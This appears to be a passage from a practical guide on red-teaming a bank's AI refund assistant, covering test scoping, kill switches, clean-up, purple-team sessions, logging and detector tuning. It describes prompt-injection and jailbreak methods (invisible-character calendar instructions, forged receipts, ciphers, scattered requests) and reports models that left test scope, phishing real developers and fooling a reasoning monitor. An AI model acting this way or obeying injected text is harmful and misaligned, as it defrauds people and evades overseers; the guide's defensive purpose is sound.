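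| Name a person who can stop the test | Further harm once anyone notices a problem | Problems that nobody reports |

The network check has to involve trying the connection, because both companies could have produced documents describing the environment as isolated. At the bank, the riskiest connection is probably the one between the rehearsal copy and the payment system. The copy should have a dummy refund tool, but engineers often build a copy by duplicating the live settings, including the payment address. Before the first rehearsal, someone should request a €1 refund on the copy and confirm with the payments department that no money moved. The same person should try to reach the live document store and an outside website from the machine that runs the red team's software, and repeat these attempts after any change to the set-up.

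Invented names need care because the more realistic they are, the more likely they are to match real ones. Suppose the red team forges a receipt from "Hartmann Elektro" and a real shop has that name. A reviewer who spots the fraud may phone the shop or block every refund that mentions it, including those of honest customers. The testers should search company registers, existing domains and the bank's customer list on the day they use a name. Checking the customer list helps prevent the bank from freezing the account of a real customer who shares an invented name. If a receipt needs a web address, the bank can register a plausible one itself.

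### What to tell an automated tester

The instructions for attack software should list the accounts and documents it may use and rule out everything else, and they must be accurate. Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they did have internet access, and that clear information about which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept them off the internet altogether.

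A list of targets may still not be enough. In a separate evaluation in July, UK AISI gave models internet access so that they could download tools. Its prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they couldn't, but OpenAI notes that the prompt didn't explain how they could use the open internet. The institute found 19 events in which models from two companies went beyond the test. According to Martin, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real developers. The bank's instructions should therefore cover methods as well as targets, for example by forbidding the software to open new accounts or contact anyone outside the chat.

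The software should also have an acceptable way to give up. Opus 4.6 had no working exit when its task became impossible, and a program that can't stop will keep trying other things. The red team can check this beforehand by giving the software an impossible task and seeing whether it stops and reports.

All of this goes only to the attacking software. The bank's assistant should receive its usual system prompt.

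### Limits that don't depend on the tester

A technical limit works even when the tester misunderstands the rules or ignores them. For Irregular's exercises, the limit would have been a network that dropped any connection to an address outside the simulation. The bank can't cut its live assistant off from its customers, so it has to put the limits around the money and the documents.

The scope's limit of 16 attempts on the refund flag and the refund tool's limit of €100 per payment don't guarantee that refunds stay within the €1,600 cap, because each attempt is a whole conversation and could produce five refunds. The control team should ask someone senior in payments, sworn to secrecy, to set two rules in the payment system. Test accounts together can receive no more than €1,600 in refunds, and a conversation that starts from a test account can pay only test accounts. The second rule blocks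 a misdirected payment without changing anything the assistant reads.

Planted documents are harder to confine. The search system could return them only to the test customers, which would protect real customers and leave the route between two test customers open. But the system would then need a list of the planted files, and an engineer who found it might work out that a test is under way. For this bank, secrecy probably matters more, since the documents concern only a discontinued savings plan. The control team can instead keep its own list and watch which conversations retrieve those files, if it can remove a file within minutes. If the planted text concerned card fees, the filter would be worth the risk to secrecy.

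### Watching, and being able to stop

Anthropic's seven runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone checking every few hours would have had a fair chance of noticing at least some of them. In the British institute's case, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is slow, but Anthropic took longer, discovering in July attacks that had begun months earlier.

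It helps to watch for connections to addresses that aren't on the permitted list, because these are suspicious whatever the model is doing. This is simpler than separating permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which Irregular had trouble doing. A model's explanations are a poor guide. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

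The bank plans only two live attempts a day, so a member of the control team can follow each one as it happens. Two automatic alarms should cover the rest of the day. The first goes off if a planted file turns up in a conversation outside the test, and the second if that conversation leads to a refund. Both should go only to the control team, because they would reveal the test to the ordinary reviewers.

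Somebody then has to act on the alarm. The European Commission's rules let the control team lead suspend a regulated test and require testers to report progress at least weekly. Weekly reports may suit people working slowly through a network, but several of the runs described above could have started, done their damage and ended within seven days.

At the bank, the control team lead holds the stop authority during working hours and a named deputy holds it at night. Either can stop the test without anyone else's agreement. A tester who sees one of the stop conditions listed in the scope halts the test at once, then calls the lead or deputy on duty. If nobody answers, the test stays halted. Restarting should be harder than stopping, so it needs the lead's written approval and a note of what has changed.

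Stopping the test takes more than halting the red team's software, because the planted documents would stay in the search and could go on misleading people. The bank's stop therefore has three parts: the software ends its session, the payment system blocks refunds to test accounts, and the control team removes the planted files. The control team should rehearse this once before 2 November and time it. If removing a file takes until the next overnight update of the search index, the bank needs to know that before a pensioner reads false advice about her savings plan.

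### Cleaning up

The European Commission lists the clean-up duties for regulated tests in Article 7(1)(g) to (i), and requires the control team to treat incomplete restoration as one of the test's risks. Under point (g), the testers and the threat intelligence provider must securely delete passwords and keys they compromised, tell the firm which accounts were affected, and store and dispose of other test data securely.

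Point (h) adds duties for the testers alone. They must shut down the channels through which they controlled compromised machines, remove backdoors and malware, and have procedures in case the firm restores an old back-up that still contains their tools. The list also includes breach notification and "scope and date kill switches", which presumably stop the testers' tools from working outside the agreed targets or after the agreed end date. The regulation puts these switches under restoration, but they are useful only if the testers build them in at the start.

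Point (i) bans uncontrolled changes and unauthorised targets. It also prohibits testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, deliberately disrupting critical or important functions, or disclosing the results without authorisation.

None of these points is specific to AI, but they fit the bank's test fairly well if the control team treats a planted document as a kind of malware. However, an assistant can keep traces of a test in places a network tester wouldn't think to look.

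| What remains | Why deleting the obvious item may not be enough | How the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | The search index may hold its own copy of the text, and a back-up may bring the file back | Ask the question that used to retrieve the document |
| Stored memories | An assistant with memory may have kept a summary of the false instruction | Inspect the memory, then ask again in a new conversation |
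| Test accounts | Reviewers may have blocked names, devices or shops connected with them | List every block made during the test and lift those that could affect real customers |
| Cached outputs | The system may reuse a stored answer to a common question after the document has gone | Clear the cache and repeat the question from another account |

The bank's assistant has no memory between conversations, so the second row should be quick to check. The control team should still check it, because someone may have since switched memory on.

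Most of the cleanup shouldn't wait until December. The red team can remove each planted document as soon as the attempt is over and its evidence is safe, so the live store never holds more than one or two. Someone other than the tester who planted the document should confirm it is gone. The test accounts have to stay, because the two teams will need them for the joint phase and the retest, but the bank can freeze them in between and return the refunds straight away.

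Test conversations may also end up in data the bank uses to train filters or count fraud. Sixteen fake refund claims won't distort the figures for an assistant that has 200,000 conversations a day, but they could skew a small collection of confirmed attacks. After the secret phase, the control team should give the engineers a list of the test conversations and let them decide which to keep.

### Finding out later that the set-up was faulty

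Some faults surface only after the clean-up. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a smaller customer of the same supplier might never have heard about such a fault. A commentary column in SC Media proposes that buyers of AI tests include a right to be told about such faults in their contracts. If the supplier discovers three months later that a test environment was misconfigured, it should be able to tell each customer whether their runs used it.

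Under the proposal, the supplier keeps a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard settings, and whether other customers shared the environment. It notifies a customer of any serious defect in the infrastructure their test used, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. On request, it also compares the customer's past runs with the faulty configuration and reports the result.

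According to the column, existing contracts usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. That can leave customers unaware of problems in other engagements, as Irregular's refusal to tell Martin about other clients shows. Clients may have heard privately, but a contract that covered those problems would let them insist on an answer.

The column limits the duty to material defects in something the customer's runs actually passed through, and doesn't ask for other clients' confidential information. Suppliers could otherwise object that every minor bug would require a round of letters, or that one client's records would reveal another's business. A harder problem is that the record may be wrong. If the design document wrongly says "no internet access" and the supplier copies that into each run's record, every record will repeat the mistake. The entry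 should give the result of the connection test on the day of the run.

For the bank, this mostly concerns the outside firm that supplies its red team, if that firm runs attacks for several clients from one shared platform. Suppose the firm discovers in February 2027 that an update made the platform ignore its list of permitted accounts from 9 to 13 November. At two attempts per working day, about 10 of the bank's 40 attempts fall in that week. If each run has a record, the bank can find those 10 and check whose accounts they touched.

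By then, however, the bank may have finished its retest and deleted the transcripts and logs, as its scope requires. It should keep the short record of each run for longer, since these records need no customer data, and the contract should require the firm to do the same. It would also be sensible to save a list of every account each attempt touched, by number only. Without that list, the firm could tell the bank which attempts were affected, but the bank could not find the customers.

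## Running a session in which the defenders watch

On Monday 30 November, the control team tells the bank's reviewers and engineers that some of the past month's refund claims were a test. The red and blue teams then have ten working days together. They spend the first two on a replay, going through their records of the 40 secret attempts one by one without attacking anything. At 15 minutes each, this takes ten hours. The red team then repeats selected attacks on the live assistant while the defenders watch their logs and alerts.

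Both sides should write up their notes before the replay, because memories of a busy month are unreliable. In tests under TIBER-EU, the red team drafts its report first. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), this report includes a timeline and an estimate of how skilled a real attacker would have needed to be. The blue team then adds its own actions to the timeline. For attacks the blue team missed, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) recommends a systematic search of all the logs, since an attack may have left entries that no detection rule covered. The blue team can reject a finding if it gives reasons, and the two sides discuss the disagreement in the replay.

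For a single assistant, a shared spreadsheet can replace both reports, as long as the red team still fills in its columns first. A single row might record that, in attempt 23, a tester claimed €90 with a forged receipt at 14:06 on 17 November and received the money a minute later. An alert reached a reviewer at 14:10, and she closed it at 14:31 as a duplicate claim. That is enough to see where the defence failed without repeating the attack, but the reviewer should get the chance to explain her decision.

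Running an attack again live takes much longer than replaying its record. The bank should save live runs for attempts it can't understand from the records, or for those where somebody can try a repair on the spot.

### One attack, step by step

SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021), from a company that sells attack-simulation software, has a routine for each attack that suits the bank well, although SCYTHE wrote it for ordinary networks. This is how it might go with a planted receipt:

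| Step | Who speaks | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the expected detection | Coordinator, then reviewers and engineers | The coordinator describes a receipt that contains instructions to the assistant. The engineers expect the refund rule to raise an alert within two minutes |
| 2. Run the attack | Tester | She uploads the receipt from a test account and announces the start time, 10:02:15 |
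| 3. Report what the screens show | Reviewer, then engineers | The reviewer has no alert. An engineer finds the refund in the log at 10:02:51 |
| 4. Compare | Tester, then everyone | The tester shows the receipt and the conversation. The rule looks for repeated refunds, and this was the account's first |
| 5. Record the gap | Coordinator | The attack was in the log, but no rule detected it. The detection engineers own the repair |
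| 6. Change one thing | Engineer | The rule now also compares each refund with the customer's card purchases |
| 7. Run it again | Tester, then reviewer | The same attack raises an alert at 10:44 |

SANS, a security training organisation, recommends agreeing the expected result and the data sources for each attack before the exercise, because colleagues and managers may expect different things. The bank's engineers might rely on reviewers to spot a forged receipt, while the reviewers assume the filter will. Discovering that misunderstanding would be a finding in itself, even before the first attack. The agreed result should specify the rule, the screen and the time limit, or people will accept any later alert as the one they expected.

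SCYTHE's red team shares its screen during the attack so that everyone can see what it looks like. The bank's tester should hold back the receipt until the defenders have reported. If they had the file name, they would find the entry in a minute, and the bank wouldn't know whether they could have found it without help. CISA's testers withheld similar details at the federal agency. Limiting each search to ten minutes keeps the session from taking all day.

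In step 6, the engineers should make one change at a time. If they rewrite the rule and also lower the filter's threshold, they won't know which change caused a new alert.

The coordinator comes from the control team and, during the session, only keeps time, takes notes and decides who speaks. Reviewers should speak before their managers, who may otherwise answer for them.

Triage is harder to retest during the session, because everyone there is waiting for the alert. If the fix was to make the alert clearer, the coordinator can place the new version among the ordinary alerts in the queue of a reviewer who isn't attending, and see what she does.

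### The shared record

Every run gets its own row in the record, even if nothing happened. The red team enters the account, the start and end times, the full text of its messages and any file it used. The blue team enters the log entries and alerts it found, and what the reviewer decided. The coordinator adds the expectation from step 1, the versions of the model, system prompt, filters and rules, the kind of gap, the change and the name of the person who will finish the repair. All times should use one clock. If the filter logs in universal time and the reviewers' screens show local time, an alert can appear to precede its attack by an hour.

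The record of each attack needs separate columns for whether it reached its flag and what the defenders did about it. If the assistant ignores a planted instruction that nobody noticed, the attack has failed, but the bank has still found a gap in its detection. That gap matters because the next version of the model might follow the same instruction.

### What happened at Block

Few companies seem to have published accounts of such sessions on an AI product. *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, from the American payments company Block, comes close. Block attacked its own employees through goose, its open-source AI agent for coding and other tasks. The test began as a secret red-team operation, but after the defenders caught it, they and the red team started working together.

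The red team first hid instructions in calendar invitations, using characters that people can't see but a model can read. This had not worked after about five days. Block gives several reasons. Employees could choose from many models, and an attack tuned for one might not work on another. Even a suitable model might not follow the instructions on a particular run. The calendar tool was also updated during the test and often fetched the wrong dates, so goose never read the invitation.

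In a second campaign, the red team persuaded employees to run a poisoned workflow, but a typo stopped the simulated malware from downloading. The team then approached goose's developers with a fake bug report, and one of them ran the workflow. Monitoring picked up unusual behaviour shortly afterwards. The defenders isolated the affected environment and worked with the red team to trace the attack from the agent's prompt to its effects on the computer.

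If Block had stopped after five days, it could have reported that its agent resisted the attack, even though a broken calendar tool was much of the reason the attack had failed. Block's account omits how long detection took and which steps the defenders missed, so other companies can't learn much from it about running the joint part.

Teams planning these sessions have more advice than experience to draw on. AWS recommends purple-team reviews of AI agents to update alarms, guardrails and response instructions. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has published discussion questions on spotting prompt injection. Permiso, a security vendor, ran a purple-team exercise with an AI agent, but the agent was the attacker. Microsoft's (2025) published lessons from its own red teaming mostly concern the attackers' work. Other companies may well run joint sessions and keep the results private, since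 an honest record would list working attacks.

### Repeating each attack

The bank has the same trouble with variable output as Block did. An attack that works one time in five will fail twice in a row 64% of the time, so the red team, which tried each attack twice in the secret phase, could easily have missed it. In the joint phase, it should therefore run each selected attack about ten times with the same wording and settings, though ten runs would still miss such an attack 11% of the time. It should record every run, because recording only the successes would make the attack appear to work every time.

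The same applies after a repair. Suppose an attack gets a refund in four of ten runs, and an engineer then rewrites the system prompt. If the new prompt made no difference, the attack would still fail twice in a row 36% of the time, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. It would fail ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. Ten runs are still too few to measure the success rate precisely.

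Engineers don't need ten runs to test a filter or rule on the saved text of an attack, because it should normally give the same result each time. This test shows whether the detector catches that text, while a fresh run through the assistant may produce a different reply, a different tool call or no tool call.

### Five kinds of gap

The coordinator should classify each defensive failure under one of the ECB's five kinds of gap, based on the first thing that went wrong, because one failure can cause another. For example, an attack that leaves no log entry also raises no alert.

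| Gap | Example at the bank | Who owns the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Activity not in the logs | The log keeps only the first 2,000 characters of a retrieved passage, and the planted instruction comes later | The engineers who run the assistant, or the supplier whose software writes the log |
| Logged but not detected | A tester works out another customer's balance through 15 harmless-looking questions, and the filter scores each one separately | The engineers who write the rules and tune the filters |
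| Alerted but badly triaged | A reviewer closes a refund alert as a duplicate claim because it has no link to the uploaded receipt | The head of fraud operations, who decides on training, staffing and what alerts show |
| Ineffective response | A reviewer ends the tester's chat session, and the tester logs in again and carries on | Whoever writes the response instructions, with the engineers who build the reviewers' controls |
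| Stopped too late to protect the goal | A reviewer freezes the account and removes the receipt within 20 minutes, but the refund took seconds | The head of customer operations, who can decide that refunds should wait |

Defenders have difficulty finding gaps in their logs alone, because they can't search for entries that don't exist. Comparing the logs with the red team's notes reveals the gaps. In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users get summaries of files without leaving an entry in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August but reportedly chose not to notify customers. The researcher who found it complained on Pistachio's website that customers' audit logs were wrong and that Microsoft didn't plan to tell them.

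*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes another case. For almost four weeks that August and September, Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions, including some related to logging itself. A customer could have found either gap by comparing its own actions with the log, but only Microsoft could fix it.

An ineffective response often means the reviewer lacked the right control. For containment, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends quarantining the data source if the assistant retrieves documents, disabling the tools if it can act, and resetting the memory if it has one. The bank's assistant retrieves documents and pays refunds, so a reviewer needs a quick way to do the first two at any hour. The framework also recommends copying the evidence before containment. A reviewer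 who deletes a planted document straight away may leave the engineers with nothing to study.

Version 4 of SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework* also defines five types of gap and replaces pass or fail with a score from 0 (no visibility) to 5 (an automated, well-tuned response). The score is useful for tracking progress over several exercises, but the type of gap is more useful for assigning follow-up work.

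### What the assistant has to log

Ordinary system monitoring can miss an attack on an AI system completely. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that receives hidden instructions from a web page and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Nothing crashes and no error appears, so the usual health metrics stay green. To reconstruct an attack like this, the bank needs the content of each step:

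- **The full prompt**, meaning everything the model received, including the system prompt and earlier messages. The log should preserve the original characters, or it may lose an instruction written in invisible ones.
- **The retrieved text** as well as the file name, since somebody may change or delete the file before the session.
- **Each tool call with its arguments**, such as the amount and the account. Microsoft also wants a record of the permissions in force, which would show whether the refund tool could have paid someone else.
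- **Filter scores**, including those of messages that the filter let through.
- **The model version**, because attempts on different versions aren't really repeats.

CoSAI's list of essential log fields covers most of this and also includes the user's identity and a session number that links the entries. It has no field for a filter's score, so a bank that copied the list would have to add one.

Engineers also need to check their default logging settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open logging standard, makes recording the messages to and from a model opt-in. If an engineer leaves this off, the log may contain token counts but no message text.

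Recording everything by default is risky because customers tell a bank's assistant about debts, divorces and illnesses. At 200,000 conversations a day, 90 days of full logs would hold 18 million conversations. A thief who copied them could learn much of what an attacker would otherwise have to trick the assistant into revealing, such as account balances. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep such logs but treat them as archives of sensitive data.

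As a compromise, the bank can keep the full text for a few weeks and a shorter record, with tool calls, scores and versions, for longer. The control team can copy the test conversations to a protected folder each week, so the bank can keep them until the retest, as promised in the scope, without keeping the full text of every customer's conversations that long. Reviewers should be able to open only conversations that raised an alert, and the system should record who opened what. The bank shouldn't log test accounts in more detail than real ones, because an engineer might notice the difference during the secret phase, and the defenders would later have more evidence than a real fraudster would leave.

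The law may also set a minimum time for keeping logs. Kovrr (2026) cites the EU AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk AI systems keep their logs for at least six months. A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the bank's lawyers should confirm that before anyone chooses a deletion date.

### What the 40 attempts show

After the replay, the invented bank has these results:

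| Outcome | Data flag | Refund flag | Planted-document flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the logs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Logged but not flagged | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Flagged but badly triaged | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Ineffective response | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Stopped too late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contained before reaching the flag | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |

The defenders contained 8 attempts and failed to contain 32, though the assistant itself may have resisted some of those 32. A better filter, which someone will probably propose after this result, could directly address only the 12 failures (37.5%) that were logged but not flagged. Three of those 12 used planted documents that never passed through the input filter, so the new filter could address them only if it also read retrieved documents.

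More flags wouldn't necessarily stop more attacks. The bank's systems flagged 22 of the 40 attempts, and the defenders contained 8 of those 22. If they handled 12 new alerts equally well, they would contain about four more attacks. A filter that blocks messages might do better, but the bank already has such filters, and testers rephrased their requests while the alerts waited for a reviewer.

The ten triage failures are probably a better place to start. Seven involve refunds, and several reviewers say in the replay that they couldn't see the receipt. Adding a link to the receipt in the alert would take much less work than building a new filter.

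The six unlogged attempts are the most awkward. In October, an engineer traced a €12 refund through the system and found a record at every stage, but that receipt was only one page long. The red team's documents were longer, and the log cut them off. Without the red team's notes, the blue team would have counted only 34 attempts. Repairing the log won't stop these attacks. They will be recorded, which moves them to the next row of the table, but they will go undetected until somebody writes a rule that detects them.

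The zero for attacks stopped too late isn't good news, because it will probably rise if triage improves. The refund tool pays within seconds, so when reviewers start recognising forged receipts, they will often do so after the money has gone. The head of customer operations will then have to decide whether refunds should wait.

The red team tried each attack twice, so the 12 unflagged attempts may be only six or seven different attacks, and one new rule could catch several of them.

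### How sessions go wrong

Some red teams keep trying to beat the defenders during joint sessions. They hold back their best attack for next year, or reword an attack after every repair until something gets through, then announce that the repair failed. Holding back may have a practical reason. SCYTHE reports that testers dislike bringing their custom tools to joint exercises, because a tool is useless for secret work once defenders recognise it. It suggests using separate people for the two jobs, or temporarily lending one tester to the blue team to prepare attacks that the red team is willing to reveal. The bank could also judge its testers on how many gaps the two teams close, and stop counting captured flags when the secret phase ends.

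The blue team may defend its record. For example, an engineer might find a log entry after searching for 20 minutes and insist that somebody would have noticed it eventually. The written expectation settles most of these arguments, since it specified an alert within two minutes. Some objections are fair, though, and a team with no proper way to raise them will start resisting everything. *Purple Team Part 2*, by the Norwegian security firm mnemonic, draws on a year of such exercises and warns that the blue team is often an afterthought and needs to take part in every stage. At the bank, the reviewers could help choose which attacks to repeat.

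Even a friendly, well-organised session can be nearly useless if both teams rehearse only attacks they already know. The red team runs the same receipts, the rules catch them, and the record fills with successes. The ECB's guidance allows for variations and new scenarios in the joint exercise, including some too risky to try in secret. The bank should reserve the last two days for these and let the defenders propose half of them. A reviewer knows which excuses real fraudsters use, and an engineer may have worried for months about the assistant's ability to change a postal address. With the control team lead's approval, the testers can try the address change next.

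## Using attack results to tune detection

By the end of the joint phase, the bank's engineers have the full text of 40 secret attempts and all their repeats. A better input filter could directly address only 12 of the 40, but the engineers may be tempted to train the filter on all of this text.

Before tuning a detector, the team should check that each attack worked for the reason recorded. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to get past filters that guard a model against questions about weapons of mass destruction. One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic found that its software had kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter flagged the answer, so retraining the filter would not have fixed the problem. Other high-scoring reports had mostly beaten the grading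 system, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

The bank could make a similar mistake if it had accidentally charged a test account the same fee twice. The refund would then be correct, and a filter trained with that conversation labelled as an attack would learn to flag honest customers.

### Six kinds of change

The bank can respond to an undetected attack in six ways, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

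| Change | Example at the bank | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Compare each refund with the customer's card purchases | An hour or two of work, then any false alerts |
| Moved threshold | Flag messages with lower filter scores | Minutes to change, then reviewers' time every day |
| Retrained classifier | Train the input filter on forged receipts | Days of preparing examples and checking harmless traffic |
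| Correlation | Add up suspicious signs across a conversation or several accounts | Weeks of work, and more stored customer data |
| Retrained model | Teach the model to ignore instructions in documents | Access to the model, computing time, and possibly a less useful assistant |
| Withdrawn permission | Let the search return only the customer's own uploads | Whatever customers could do before and now can't |

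Even the easiest change can cause false alarms. The new refund rule from the joint session caught the repeated attack, but it would also flag every honest fee refund, because a refund of a €12 card fee, for example, has no matching card purchase. The engineer can discover this quickly by running the rule over last month's refunds, and then add the bank's own fees to the comparison.

Withdrawing a permission comes last because customers usually lose something they used. If nobody used it, this may be the cheapest repair of all.

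### How many alerts are real

Where to set the input filter's threshold depends partly on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are attacks. Suppose that 20 of the bank's 200,000 daily conversations are attacks, and that engineers can choose between two settings:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
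| Attacks flagged per day | 18 | 16 |
| False alerts per day | About 200 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 44% |
| Review time at three minutes per alert | About 11 hours | Under 2 hours |

The loose threshold catches nine attacks in ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. With nearly 200,000 harmless conversations a day, that means nearly 200 false alerts a day, which far outnumber the real ones. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same filter would raise 900 real alerts and one false one. A vendor who quotes figures from such a set may be honest, but the bank will never see that ratio of real to false alerts in service.

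The choice of threshold depends mainly on how much a missed attack costs. The loose threshold catches two more attacks a day than the strict one and takes about nine more hours of review. If a fraudster can steal at most €100 per attack, the bank will probably spend more on reviewers than it saves. If a fraudster could change a customer's postal address and intercept a new card, the extra review might be worth paying for.

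Reviewers' accuracy also affects which threshold is better. In the secret phase, the defenders contained 8 of the 22 attempts that the bank's systems flagged, or 36%. At that rate, they would contain 6.5 attacks a day with the loose threshold and 5.8 with the strict one. But the same staff would have six times as long for each alert under the strict threshold. If the extra time raised their success rate to 41%, they would contain as many attacks with the strict threshold as with the loose one, and at any higher rate they would contain more.

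If a false flag only creates an alert, it takes a reviewer three minutes to check. If the filter blocks the message, an honest customer can't get it through. The bank can use two thresholds, blocking only the messages with the highest scores and sending the next group to a reviewer.

Nobody knows the true number of attacks, and an estimate based on the attacks the bank has found will be too low. At the loose threshold, less than 1% of alerts would be real with 2 attacks a day, compared with 47% during a wave of 200 a day. It may therefore make sense to keep the threshold strict in ordinary weeks and loosen it when confirmed attacks increase.

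To set their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first limited how many harmless messages the filters could refuse. On one collection of ordinary multi-message chats, they allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. They then tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that stopped the most attacks. The bank could likewise start from how many alerts its reviewers have time to check. Two hours a day is enough for 40.

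Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 19 conversations. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag an average of 0.5 conversations in a sample that size. A better method is to run the new filter silently on live traffic and record what it would have flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with a later system throughout December 2025.

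The earlier prototype, which the outsiders attacked, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. At the bank, that would mean 88,000 refusals a day. The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the later filters covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied its new method to the original range of topics, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is still far below 44%, but the outsiders never attacked the improved filters, so the evidence for their strength comes from automated tests.

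### Rules and retrained classifiers

A detection rule catches only what its author thought to describe. Purpura and colleagues note the same limit in keyword lists for judging a model's answers, which are easy to adjust but miss any idea not on the list. A trained classifier can learn a more general pattern if it has enough varied examples, but a red team may supply only a handful.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to address this shortage. Since no defence has proved unbreakable, the researchers suggest watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole class after seeing a few examples. A language model writes variants of each example in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 variants for each of six attack families, including direct requests to relax the rules without role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation,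 and ciphers.

The researchers compared five ways of using the variants. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules. In another, they retrained the classifier that screens incoming messages. They then tested each defence on new attacks of the kind used to build it and on altered versions, which might use a different cipher or add spelling mistakes.

Given one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold, and of altered ones more than 15-fold. The written rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on altered ones. Without the variants, 12% of attacks on the classifier succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

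Refusals of harmless messages hardly rose, but this result is probably too favourable. The harmless test messages came from the same public collection as those in the training data, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the low refusal rate. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, rather than having someone try to get past the new filter.

The approach requires someone to notice the first attack, and it works best when each failure does little harm. The bank's €100 limit makes refunds a fairly good fit. The bank could write a rule on the day it finds an attack, retrain the filter over the following days, and then remove the rule if it catches nothing that the new filter misses. If the bank skips that last step, it will accumulate old rules that staff are afraid to delete.

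### When attackers adapt too

A public contest tested a similar cycle of attack and repair against attackers who could adapt. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated email assistant that participants tried to hijack with prompt injections. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the assistant, get past any detector and make the assistant send a message the user hadn't requested. Participants knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every attempt.

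In the first phase, 621 people made 370,724 submissions in eight weeks. The organisers then strengthened the defences by updating a classifier already used in commercial products, rewriting the instructions for a language model that judged emails, and adding a blocklist that also caught paraphrases of earlier attacks. Another 218 people joined for the second phase, which had 90,916 submissions.

Fewer attacks succeeded in the second phase, though some still did. It is hard to say how much any one repair helped, because the organisers changed several defences at once, used only the two simplest of the four email set-ups and received far fewer submissions.

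Text classifiers detected only 60–68% of attacks, partly because successful attack emails could look like ordinary business messages. The language model used as a judge detected 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it as to beat the classifiers.

The bank would have to measure such a judge's false positives on its own traffic before installing it. The organisers had calibrated their classifiers only to keep false positives below 5%, and at the bank a 5% rate would mean almost 10,000 false alerts a day.

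Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that attacks caught by detectors were much more likely to trigger the email tool than attacks that escaped detection. Disguising an instruction well enough to get past a detector seems to make the assistant less likely to follow it. A filter can therefore reduce successful attacks even when attackers learn to evade it.

### Giving detectors more to work with

Some attacks escape detection because each detector checks only part of the exchange. Anthropic's first filters checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe two families of jailbreak that exploited this. In one, the attacker scatters a request through harmless text and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in code words that look innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question.

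Anthropic's fix was a classifier that assesses the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison, and the two systems protected different models.

The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

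final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them works better than using either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version needs about one-fortieth of the compute the single classifier does and refuses 0.05% of traffic. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to all eight test questions.

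At the same proportions, the bank would send 11,000 conversations a day to the second check and about 100 to a reviewer or a refusal message. Reviewers would need 550 hours a day to read all 11,000. Many false positives are acceptable at the first check because it only passes conversations on, but an attack it misses never reaches the second. If the first check catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 92% of those, the system detects about 90% overall.

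The bank rents its model, so it could use a probe only if the provider offered one. It could instead use a small classifier as the first check, as Anthropic did in an intermediate version. That version also used much less compute than the single classifier, but expert testers outside the paid programme eventually broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

Even a detector that reads a whole exchange may miss the attack in which a tester works out another customer's balance through 15 harmless-looking questions. To catch it, the bank needs correlation, which means looking for patterns across many messages or accounts. It could keep a running total of suspicious signs for each conversation. The total should count only specific signs, such as questions about somebody else's account, so that it doesn't penalise people just for asking a lot of questions.

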